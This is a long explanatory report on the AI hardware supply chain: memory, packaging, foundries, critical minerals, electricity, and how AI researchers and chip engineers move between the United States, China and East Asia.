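An accelerator is idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this delay by sitting right beside the processor and connecting to it through thousands of wires. To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds memory chips thinner than a hair. It then stacks twelve or more of them and connects them through tiny vertical holes, and one bad chip or connection can ruin the whole stack.

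Only three companies make HBM in large volumes: South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, and America's Micron. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung had only 21% a quarter earlier, so the order among the three can change quickly. Becoming a fourth large producer is much harder. China's CXMT already has 9% of the market for DRAM, the type of memory chip stacked to make HBM, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but it has yet to prove that it can make HBM at scale.

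Memory costs far more than the processor in leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up 63% of the chips' component costs at the end of 2025, packaging 15% and the processor dies 13%. These shares exclude the designer's profit and the networking equipment. South Korea's part in AI is therefore bigger than the usual focus on Taiwan suggests.

The next step is to join the processor dies to the memory. TSMC does this with a technique called CoWoS, which places them side by side on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring and mounts that layer on a small circuit board called a substrate. The parts expand by different amounts when they heat up, so they can warp or crack, and a failure at this stage can waste a set of good dies and memory stacks. According to Epoch AI, nearly all high-end AI accelerators use CoWoS. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month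 at the end of 2023, and analysts expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026.

That expansion came in response to a shortage. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies. The rest of the dies went into phones, computers and other products. The four companies could have outbid phone makers for more dies, but there was no similar supply of packaging or memory to bid for.

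Nvidia is now paying to expand capacity at these bottlenecks. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) describes agreements worth almost $3 billion with Amkor, an American packaging company, and billions more in investment at SPIL in Taiwan. Another Taiwanese company, Kinsus, is to increase the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia by a factor of more than 3.5. Most such substrates contain an insulating film made by the Japanese company Ajinomoto.

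Finally, Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron put the chips on circuit boards and build the racks, in Taiwan and in countries including Mexico and the United States. The work is demanding because a rack draws as much power as a street of houses and needs liquid cooling, but assembly is easier to move than chipmaking. LaRocca points out that an AI rack contains more than 4,500 packaged chips. Many are cheap chips that regulate power, and a shortage of those can also delay a rack.

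| Step | Leading firms | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU design | Nvidia (US) | 93% of server GPU revenue, 2024 | Signal Integrity Journal |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Monopoly of the US and its partners | Goujon and colleagues |
| Advanced logic fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | TSMC about 90% of capacity | Epoch AI |
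| All contract chipmaking | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | The Tribune |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | IEEE |
| Etching, deposition and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Monopoly of the US and its partners in advanced tools | Goujon and colleagues |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm (Japan) | Monopoly of the US and its partners | Goujon and colleagues |
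| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Virtually all high-end AI accelerators | Epoch AI |

### Why there are so few suppliers

At the start of the century, about two dozen companies could make the most advanced logic chips. Most dropped out because each generation of factory cost more than the last, and only a company with enormous sales could earn the money back. The analyst Lu Hsing-chih puts TSMC's capital spending at $62 billion in 2026 and expects at least $93 billion in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026). Samsung's foundry division had total revenue of $12.6 billion in 2025, according to Evertiq. Samsung can subsidise its foundry with profits from memory, but a company with only that foundry's revenue could not keep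 up.

The foundry with the most orders learns fastest how to raise its yield, the share of dies that work, because foundries improve by processing many wafers, finding out what went wrong and adjusting the machines. A higher yield makes each working die cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a 3-nanometre wafer costs a customer about $20,000. If the wafer holds 60 large dies, each working die costs $833 at a 40% yield and $417 at an 80% yield. The better yield attracts more orders, which widens the foundry's lead.

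Much of what a foundry learns this way is tacit knowledge, which the Gillis found so important in stealth aircraft. It consists of thousands of small adjustments and stays with the engineers and technicians who made them. Karsten and Koslosky (2026) similarly argue in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* that factories cannot run at scale without a steady supply of workers with specialised skills and experience.

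Specialisation let a few companies collect enough orders to pay for advanced factories and research. TSMC sells no chips of its own, so competitors such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple can show it their designs without helping a rival. Their combined orders fill factories that none of them could fill alone. For years, phone sales paid for most of the manufacturing progress that AI now depends on. ASML also sells to every leading chipmaker, which spreads the cost of its research over all of them.

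Suppliers and customers also adapt to one another over many years. TSMC tunes its process to ASML's machines and a particular resist, Synopsys tunes its software to TSMC's process, and Nvidia designs its chips around both. A company with a better version of one part would still have to make it work with all the others. The lithography pioneers that Adner and Kapoor studied faced the same difficulty.

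None of the leaders has always led. Intel made the best logic chips in the world until the late 2010s, and ASML became the largest lithography company only in 2002, according to *ASML Holding*. Both TSMC and ASML were followers that pulled ahead when the technology changed. But they were already large and experienced by then, and fewer companies like that are left to do the same.

### Why the United States leads in design but can't make its best chips alone

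American companies had 53.4% of worldwide chip sales in 2025, their highest share since 1984, according to LaRocca, who works for the American industry's trade association. Most of the leading designers are American because the United States has many chip engineers, a lot of venture capital and the largest customers. Designers also avoided the cost of building factories by leaving manufacturing to others, and governments in Taiwan and South Korea were willing to help pay for the factories.

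Teece feared that a country in this position would lose most of the profit to its manufacturers. So far Nvidia is an exception. In the quarter to October, it made a profit of $65.3 billion, or 56% of its $115.8 billion in revenue, because no other company sells a complete substitute for its chips and CUDA. But Teece was right that owners of scarce factories gain bargaining power. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and that long-term memory contracts account for most of the latest increase.

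Earning a large share of the profits doesn't make a country self-sufficient. A Rubin GPU needs all its inputs, so the scarcest one limits how many Nvidia can sell. If the United States made everything except EUV machines, its factories could replace old chips but not build many new lines for the best ones. If it lacked only HBM, it could make the processors but not the memory that goes beside them. The United States depends on Taiwan for the processor dies and most of the packaging, on South Korea for most of the memory, on the Netherlands and Germany for lithography, and on Japan for resist, wafers and coating tools. New American factories are starting to reduce the dependence on Taiwan, but they buy the same foreign machines and materials.

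Foreign chipmakers and their suppliers also depend on the United States. TSMC and Samsung design their processes with American software and run them with American etching, deposition and inspection tools, and ASML can't build an EUV machine without the light source from San Diego. Foreign chipmakers also need American customers, since Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

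A company can also manufacture outside its home country. Micron is the only American maker of HBM, but it is adding memory production in Taiwan and advanced packaging in Singapore (김, 2026, *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*, in South Korea's Herald Business). Buying from Micron gives Nvidia an American supplier, but an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could still interrupt deliveries.

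## Who controls the minerals and electricity that AI needs?

Chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on imported materials, several of which come mainly from China. The finished chips need electricity, and China can add supply more easily than the United States. China is therefore strong at both ends of the AI value chain, but it is weak in the middle, where companies design and make the best chips.

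### What the materials do

Gallium forms compounds that handle radio signals and high voltages better than silicon does, and some of them can produce laser light. Data centres use these compounds in optical links and, increasingly, in power supplies. Most gallium comes from bauxite, the ore of aluminium, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's (USGS) annual review of minerals. Germanium in the glass core of optical fibres helps keep the light from escaping.

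Tungsten fills the vertical contacts that connect a chip's transistors to the wiring above them. Chipmakers are minor customers, since about 60% of American consumption goes into hard parts for cutting and drilling (Saloum, 2026, *Tungsten*).

The rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly abundant in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine (Johnston, 2026, *Rare Earths*). Four of them go into the strong permanent magnets in the motors of chipmaking tools, robots and electric cars. Magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

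Silicon wafers start in a crucible of high-purity quartz. Manufacturers melt silicon in it and slowly pull out a single crystal, so impurities in the crucible can end up in the wafer. The best quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, and is more than 99.999% pure. China announced large reserves of its own in April 2025, but in early tests that quartz was 99.995 to 99.998% pure (Goodin, 2026, *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*), so it had at least two to five times as many impurities as Spruce Pine's.

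Chipmaking also needs neon and helium. Neon is the main gas in the lasers of older lithography machines, which still print the less detailed layers of advanced chips. Producers extract it from air, so a country without deposits can make its own. Helium cools wafers and carries reactive chemicals. It also reveals leaks in vacuum chambers, because its atoms slip through holes too small for other gases. Helium comes from natural gas fields, and few countries produce much of it, as Goodin (2026) shows in *Helium and Rare Gases*.

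| Material | Leading suppliers (2025 unless stated) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gallium | China, 99% | Schnebele |
| Germanium | China, about 79% | Goujon and colleagues |
| Mined tungsten | China, 79% | Saloum |
| Mined rare earths | China, 69%; United States, 13% | Johnston |
| Refined rare earths for magnets | China, 91% (2024) | IEA |
| Rare-earth magnets | China, 94% (2024) | IEA |
| High-purity quartz | United States; no world total | Goodin |
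| Neon | United States, 14%; no breakdown of the rest | Goodin |
| Helium | United States, 43%; Qatar, 33% | Goodin |

### Why China does most of the refining

China's mineral reserves don't explain its share of production. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) ranks China as the largest producer of 39 minerals in 2023, with its share of world output reaching 98% for gallium. Its share of world reserves was much smaller, between 20% and 52%.

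The difference is mostly in refining, which turns ore into a pure metal or compound. Rare earths are especially hard to refine because they are chemically similar. In 2022 the United States mined 42,500 tonnes of them, exported about as much, and produced only 95 tonnes of refined compounds and metals. Its refined output had grown to 8,900 tonnes by 2025, but by Johnston's figures it still imported two-thirds of the refined material it used.

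China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA tracks closely, with an average share of around 70% (Electric Energy Online, 2026). The lead is still growing in most of them. According to the IEA, the top refining country's average share outside rare earths rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The top country's share of rare earth refining fell modestly because of new American projects and higher production in Malaysia.

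The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* reports that refineries outside the leading country cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. If a Chinese refinery spends $100 to produce a kilogram of some metal, a foreign one would therefore spend about $150. At a price of $140, the Chinese refinery would earn $40 per kilogram over its running costs, while the foreign one would lose $10 even before counting the cost of building the plant.

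China's advantage comes partly from scale. In 2024 its factories used more than half of the world's copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and magnet rare earths, according to Goujon and colleagues, so its refineries have large customers close by. They also have a choice of equipment, whereas outside China only one company supplies the machines for an important step in making the best magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

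The leader also has an advantage in minerals that are produced as by-products. Bauxite contains only about 50 parts per million of gallium, so an aluminium producer won't process more ore just because the price of gallium has doubled. New supply has to come from fitting recovery equipment to existing plants, which favours the country with the most plants. China's share of copper-smelting capacity has grown from around 15% in 2005 to 50%, and smelters now compete so fiercely for ore that the benchmark fee mines pay them fell to zero in 2026. Fees for zinc, the main source of germanium outside China's coal industry, have turned negative. If smelters outside China close, the supply of their by-products will be lost too.

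A new producer also risks a fall in prices after it opens. China produced about 900,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025 but has the capacity for 1.6 million, so it could easily flood the market. Chinese export controls have made gallium around five times as expensive in Europe as in China. That gap gives rivals a reason to start producing, but it could disappear as soon as Beijing relaxed the controls. Investors therefore want a guaranteed price, which usually requires government help.

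Money alone can't quickly replace China's supply of rare earths. Goujon and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average. Some refining and magnet-making equipment takes several years to obtain, and operators then need time to learn to make a product pure enough for customers. Jackson and Parodi, in *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much*, report that the West will still rely on China for 91% of its heavy rare earths in 2030, even if every planned project opens on time. But the IEA estimates that meeting the rest of the world's demand for magnet rare earths without China would cost $60 billion over ten years, less than the cost of two gigawatt-scale data centres.

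### How much would a shortage hurt?

AI needs such small amounts of most of these materials that even a huge price rise would hardly matter. America's imports of gallium metal cost about $15 million in 2025. The danger is that a factory can't get the material at any price. When Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets fell sharply in the spring of 2025, some carmakers had to stop production temporarily, although rare earths make up less than 1% of the value of a car.

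Stockpiles can delay shortages at little cost. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost countries other than the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year combined. But existing stocks are often small. American gallium users held 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks. Imports more than doubled that year while consumption barely changed, so someone other than these users was probably building a reserve.

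With more time, buyers can also learn to use less. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan cut its demand for them by 30%. Quartz, a chokepoint the United States controls, is hard to replace. The Spruce Pine mines, which Hurricane Helene cut off in September 2024 (TechInsights, *Hurricane Helene Disrupts Access to the World's most Critical Quartz Mine*), produce purer quartz than any source in Africa, Brazil or Russia. Synthetic quartz costs around $200,000 a tonne, against at most $12,000 for natural quartz.

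Germanium is the best test among the minerals because China has already cut the supply. It began requiring export licenses in August 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that China's germanium metal exports fell about 80%, from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 in the same months of 2025. The average European price doubled in 2025 to $4,100 a kilogram.

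American imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds, from 21,000 to 7,000 kilograms. The metal goes mainly into infrared lenses, satellite solar cells and radiation detectors, while fibre manufacturers use germanium dioxide and tetrachloride. The United States gets most of its dioxide from Belgium and Canada, and those imports rose from 11,000 to 17,000 kilograms, so total imports fell by only a quarter. Tolcin thinks buyers were stocking up before possible tariffs on Canada, so the rise in dioxide imports may not last. Belgium also relies partly on China, and took about a quarter of its remaining exports.

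Other users can give up some germanium. Lens makers can switch to a different kind of glass, and they already recycle much of what they grind away. Fibre manufacturers have fewer options because, as the IEA points out, germanium has few substitutes in high-performance fibre. Demand for fibre has also grown. Goujon and colleagues say that a rack of AI processors can require dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary server rack.

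The high price has also brought little new supply. An Alaskan zinc mine sends germanium-bearing ore to a Canadian refinery. But a similar mine in Tennessee suspended work in November 2023, three months after China's licensing began, and had not reopened by the end of 2025. Goujon and colleagues suggest that data-centre companies could commit to buying from American, Canadian and Belgian producers, with a minimum price to protect the newcomers. The companies could afford it, since American imports of germanium metal and dioxide cost $66 million in 2025, less than 0.01% of what five American technology companies were expected to invest in AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026.

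So far the shortage has made germanium expensive without stopping the data-centre boom. A complete cut-off lasting several years would be a harder test, especially if Belgium lost its Chinese supply as well.

### Helium and the war in the Gulf

At the beginning of March 2026, Iranian strikes stopped production at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, and removed about 30% of the world's helium supply. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry helium (Small, 2026, *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry*). Helium prices rose by 40 to 100% within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

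Chipmakers were badly exposed because South Korea had bought nearly 65% of its helium from Qatar the year before, and Taiwan had bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports there. Taiwan's share had risen from 46% four years earlier, even as governments were talking about diversifying, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

Even so, the disruption doesn't seem to have reduced production much at the leading chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Jacobs reported in March that SK Hynix had adequate stocks and that TSMC expected no significant short-term effect (*Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*). TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were full in the second quarter. By July, all three countries were buying more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from anywhere else (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium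 source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

American helium exports could not have replaced Qatar's output for every buyer, because the United States exported 38 million cubic metres in 2025 and Qatar produced 63 million. But chipmakers can outbid most other users. In the United States, semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres together use 17% of the helium, the same share as balloons and airships. Chip factories can therefore keep running even when the wider market is severely short of helium.

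China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, takes this as a sign that Beijing expected the trouble to last. The direct effect must have been small, since China produces less than 2% of the world's helium. The larger change is that Asian chipmakers now depend more on American helium. Wang (2026) warns in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that this creates a new concentration risk.

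### Who can power more computing?

Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres, more than double the capacity they project for the United States. Much of that electricity would come from coal plants that China has already built. China has been adding roughly 100 GW of coal capacity a year, and most of its plants run well under half the time. Running 100 GW of these plants at 80% of capacity instead of 45%, for example, would supply another 35 GW on average.

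China loses much of this advantage because its chips are less energy-efficient. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, built from its Ascend 910C chips, uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same amount of computing. If China filled its data centres with Huawei's systems, 280 GW would power only as much computing as about 110 GW would with Nvidia's. By Goujon and colleagues' figures, the United States will have less than 140 GW, so the two countries could power roughly similar amounts of computing.

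That result depends on the efficiency gap staying the same until 2030. If Nvidia improved faster and the ratio grew to four, China's electricity would power only as much computing as 70 GW would with Nvidia chips. If Huawei caught up, China could power more than twice as much computing as the United States.

For now, China is much shorter of chips than of electricity. In the most optimistic scenario that Goujon and colleagues consider, it makes enough processor dies for about six million Ascend chips in 2027. If each chip draws 2 kW, including its share of cooling and networking, the chips will need 12 GW in total, about 4% of the power available in 2030. Inefficient chips also raise costs only modestly. If energy is 5% of the cost of training a model, using 2.5 times as much adds 7.5% to the total. Inefficiency is a bigger problem in export markets, where customers may not be able to get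 the extra power.

The United States has the opposite problem. Its companies can buy the best chips but may not have enough electricity to run them. Generators and grid equipment have long order backlogs, and new power plants and data centres need permits and have to wait for a grid connection. Goujon and colleagues expect these obstacles to prevent large additions to the grid before 2030 beyond those already planned. In the meantime, existing gas and coal plants will have to generate more electricity. Advanced nuclear reactors, geothermal plants and long-duration storage could help in the 2030s if companies can build them at a reasonable cost.

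Other countries can ease the shortage. Japanese and South Korean manufacturers are preparing to make more generators and grid equipment, and American companies can build data centres abroad. In India alone, the data centre projects announced since 2025 would need nearly 20 GW of power if all went ahead.

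## Which countries have the people who build AI and chips?

Most leading AI researchers work in the United States or China, while many of the most experienced chip engineers work in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The researchers design and train models, and the engineers run chip factories and build the machines inside them. Few people do both. Governments control these people less than any other input to AI. Mines and power stations can't move, and customs officers can stop machines at the border, but skilled people can resign, emigrate and take what they know with them.

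### Counting AI researchers

Most studies of AI talent count authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. The think tank MacroPolo, which has since closed, introduced this method with the 2019 conference and repeated it for 2022 in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). It drew a random sample of papers and looked up where each author had earned a first degree, done graduate work and found a job. MacroPolo used the country of the first degree as a proxy for country of origin. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* counts someone at an American office of the Chinese company Tencent as working in the United States.

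Two teams have since counted authors at the 2025 conference. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 papers. Carnegie China, a research centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used career histories that authors had entered on the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, as Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains. The workplace figures for 2019 and 2022 below come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

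| Conference | Authors traced | First degree in China | Work in the US | Work in China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 675 | 29% | 59% | 11% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 867 | 47% | 42% | 28% | MacroPolo; Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2025 | Almost 4,000 | 50% | 32% | 37% | The Economist |
| 2025 | More than 10,000 | 57% | 34% | 41% | Stan |

The change since 2019 is much too large to be a sampling error, but China's lead in 2025 is less certain. MacroPolo's 2022 sample had a margin of error of seven percentage points, and Carnegie China gives somewhat different figures for the same conference (46% in the United States and 27% in China). Carnegie China's sample is large but not random, since it covers only the roughly 40% of authors with full career histories. If the United States led by five points among the other 60%, China's overall lead would disappear. The Economist's random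 sample also puts China ahead, which makes such a US lead less likely.

Counting authors also misses people who don't publish, which is a more serious problem. The Economist points out that America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories, while Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion. Author counts also give a student with one accepted paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory. Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still students, compared with around 30% in the West, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Among authors chosen to present their papers in talks, roughly the top 2%, the United States was still far ahead in 2022, according to MacroPolo.

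The next count may be harder to interpret, because China's share of authors could fall even if no researchers move. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would reject papers from institutions under US sanctions. It reversed the decision four days later, but by then Chinese scientific bodies had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

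### China trains its own researchers and America imports them

China's rise comes almost entirely from people who grew up there. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that 69% of authors with a Chinese first degree now work in China, up from 57% in 2022. These graduates are 57% of all authors, so those who stayed or returned make up about 39% of the total. Only 41% of all authors work in China, so fewer than one in 20 of the researchers there can have taken a first degree elsewhere.

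Only 13% of authors took their first degree in the United States. Although 89% of them work there, they fill just a third of the country's research jobs, and immigrants who studied elsewhere fill most of the rest. The Economist found that Chinese and American graduates each made up about 35% of authors at American institutions.

China has tried to attract foreign researchers with a new visa and generous grants, but with little success. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that there are 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every one who has moved the other way. The United States can therefore recruit from the whole world, but only while people want to come, whereas China relies mostly on its own huge supply of researchers.

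### Have Chinese researchers stayed in America?

Sheehan and Zhuang looked again at the 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Chinese students with American doctorates had stayed at about the same rate before relations between the two countries got worse. With only 100 people in the sample, the true share of researchers who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

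The ten who left are disproportionately important. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at technology giants and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot after earning his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers and found that most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. Sheehan and Zhuang's result, which this seems to contradict, is the better guide to how many leave the United States, because a study of a Chinese company's staff is bound to find people who went to China. Their study has the opposite bias, because it covers people at American institutions and so leaves out those who had already gone home. The Hoover study is more useful for showing how little a leading Chinese laboratory needs foreign training.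 Of the 271 researchers whose affiliations are known, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

The United States can gain fewer AI researchers even if few leave, because fewer arrive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks people who write AI research or invent AI technology, and finds that America's net gain from migration fell from about 325 people a month in 2022 to 26 in 2025. A summary of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, describes an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of people moving to the United States. This is misleading because the accompanying chart shows arrivals minus departures. If arrivals stayed at 1,000 while departures rose from 700 to 970, the net gain would fall by 90%, from 300 to 30.

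The Stanford data also leave out talent in China, so they are a poor guide to movement between the two rivals. The net gain they show, 26 people a month, adds only about 0.14% a year to the 220,520 such people already in the United States. BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) uses a wider definition and gives a more positive picture, with 488,000 AI workers in the United States and a net inflow of 32,000 over three years. BCG expects tighter immigration rules to harm the next generation of top researchers more than the existing workforce, which fits the other evidence. The United States is keeping its current AI workers but may be failing to gain the people who would have led its laboratories in ten years.

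### Pay and visas

Chinese companies used to pay much less than Silicon Valley, but Damien Ma, who runs Carnegie China, thinks their pay is now fairly close. The Business Times' *归国者* quotes a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore who says large Chinese technology companies offer technical managers 2 to 3 million yuan a year, or roughly $290,000 to $430,000. Recruiters cited in InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026) say that more than 30 senior researchers moved from the United States to China in a year, up from fewer than ten the year before. They included Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. Thirty is a tiny share of America's researchers, but a company may need to hire only one or two to learn what a rival has already tried.

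The United States has meanwhile made it harder for foreign workers and students to enter. Stan reports that the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for a new H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers. The richest companies can absorb this fee, which is less than a third of a year's pay for a junior scientist earning $350,000 at a leading laboratory, but smaller employers may not be able to. Students, who would become the next researchers, face delays and suspicion even before they look for work. According to InfoCom, the share of engineers at Tsinghua University applying to American institutions has fallen from 50% before 2020 to 20%.

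### China's limits on leaving

The Chinese government increasingly treats the country's AI researchers as strategic assets. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. By May 2026, people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). It isn't clear which jobs or levels of seniority the rule covers.

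Chinese regulators have acted against an AI start-up that moved abroad. Manus, which was founded in China, moved to Singapore in July 2025, partly because an American investment had brought scrutiny from Washington and partly because Anthropic had stopped serving Chinese users. Meta then agreed to buy it. Chinese regulators objected that Manus had taken 40 core technical staff and their data out of the country. They barred its co-founders from leaving China and demanded that Meta undo the $2 billion purchase (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Another company, MiroMind, had arranged for some of its Chinese researchers to work in Japan and Singapore, where it could rent more computing power. After the Manus case, it separated its Chinese and foreign operations and stopped them sharing code.

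Travel limits can keep people in China, but they also give Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to come home. Ma argues that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. The risk for Beijing is considerable because its AI companies owe much to founders and chief scientists who chose to return after studying or working in America.

### What chip engineers know

Nobody seems to have counted chip engineers as carefully as AI researchers. The engineers publish less because their employers treat most of what they learn as a trade secret. One clue is Stanford HAI's finding that 20% of South Korea's AI authors and inventors specialise in hardware and related fields, the highest share of any country it covers.

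Their knowledge is also harder to write down. A process recipe lists the temperatures, gases and times for every step, but two machines of the same model behave slightly differently, and both drift as their parts wear. When the yield falls, an experienced engineer recognises the pattern of defects and has an idea of which step to check. A newcomer with the same recipe may have to test dozens of steps, and each test can take weeks because the wafers must first go through the rest of the factory.

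The career of Liang Mong-song shows how much one manager can contribute, and how hard that contribution is to measure. Liang spent 17 years at TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, which then produced 14-nanometre chips before TSMC had its equivalent ready. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry, which was having trouble with its 28-nanometre process. Two years later it was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips. In a letter threatening to resign in 2020, Liang wrote that his team had done in three years what normally takes ten or more. Liang could tell the team which approaches were worth trying, but he could not have run the factory without its more than 2,000 engineers, or without SMIC's state money and foreign machines.

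The Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT has drawn on people from Samsung. In February 2025 a court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking 18-nanometre DRAM technology to CXMT. Later that year prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer generation of the technology, and alleged that one former Samsung researcher had copied out hundreds of process steps by hand. The prosecutors said CXMT still had to hire experienced Korean engineers to make use of such notes.

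### How governments try to keep chip engineers

Taiwan told recruitment companies in 2021 to remove advertisements for jobs in mainland China. The following year it made stealing key technologies for a hostile foreign power punishable by up to 12 years in prison. South Korea lets companies in strategic industries sign agreements that stop key experts from joining foreign competitors. Those companies can also ask the government for the experts' travel records. In October 2022, the United States required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Equipment companies pulled American staff out of those factories within days.

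These rules are easiest to enforce against people who change jobs openly. Taiwanese investigators have accused SMIC and other Chinese firms of recruiting through companies that pose as Taiwanese or foreign-owned. The American rule depends on nationality, which people can change. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, gave up his American citizenship and took Chinese citizenship again.

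Taiwan worries about American chipmakers as well as Chinese ones. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice-president who had joined Intel after retiring, over the possible transfer of trade secrets. Intel denied the allegation. The United States wants Taiwan to keep its engineers away from Chinese foundries, but American foundries have just as much to gain from hiring them.

### Staffing a factory in Arizona

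TSMC tried to move this knowledge to its plant in Phoenix, Arizona. It sent about 600 American engineers to Taiwan for a year or more of training. But in July 2023 it had to postpone the start of production from 2024 to 2025, because it couldn't find enough workers in Arizona with experience installing chipmaking equipment. It brought in hundreds of technicians from Taiwan, over the objections of local building unions, which wanted the jobs for their members. By mid-2024 about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

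The factory started production, and TSMC reported yields comparable to those of its factories in Taiwan. So tacit knowledge can move overseas in a few years, but in this case TSMC paid for the move, lent its best people and used machines it already understood. A Chinese foundry that hires former TSMC staff has none of that help. The United States will also continue to depend on Taiwanese engineers for as long as TSMC's research teams in Taiwan develop each new process.

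### Will AI make scarce experts less important?

If AI systems could do all of a researcher's work, a laboratory could expand its research by adding chips instead of hiring people, and it would matter much less where researchers live. The United States would probably gain most, because it has more chips and its inflow of foreign talent is shrinking. Even models that can't fully replace a researcher could change how many researchers a country needs.

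Suppose AI does 90% of the work on each project, so that one person can run ten projects instead of one. A country with 1,000 researchers can then run 10,000 projects, but a rival with 2,000 researchers and the same AI can run 20,000. The rival keeps its advantage unless it runs out of computing power. If it has only enough chips for 5,000 projects, it needs only 500 of its researchers. Partial automation therefore makes talent less important mainly by making chips the tighter limit, as they may already be for China.

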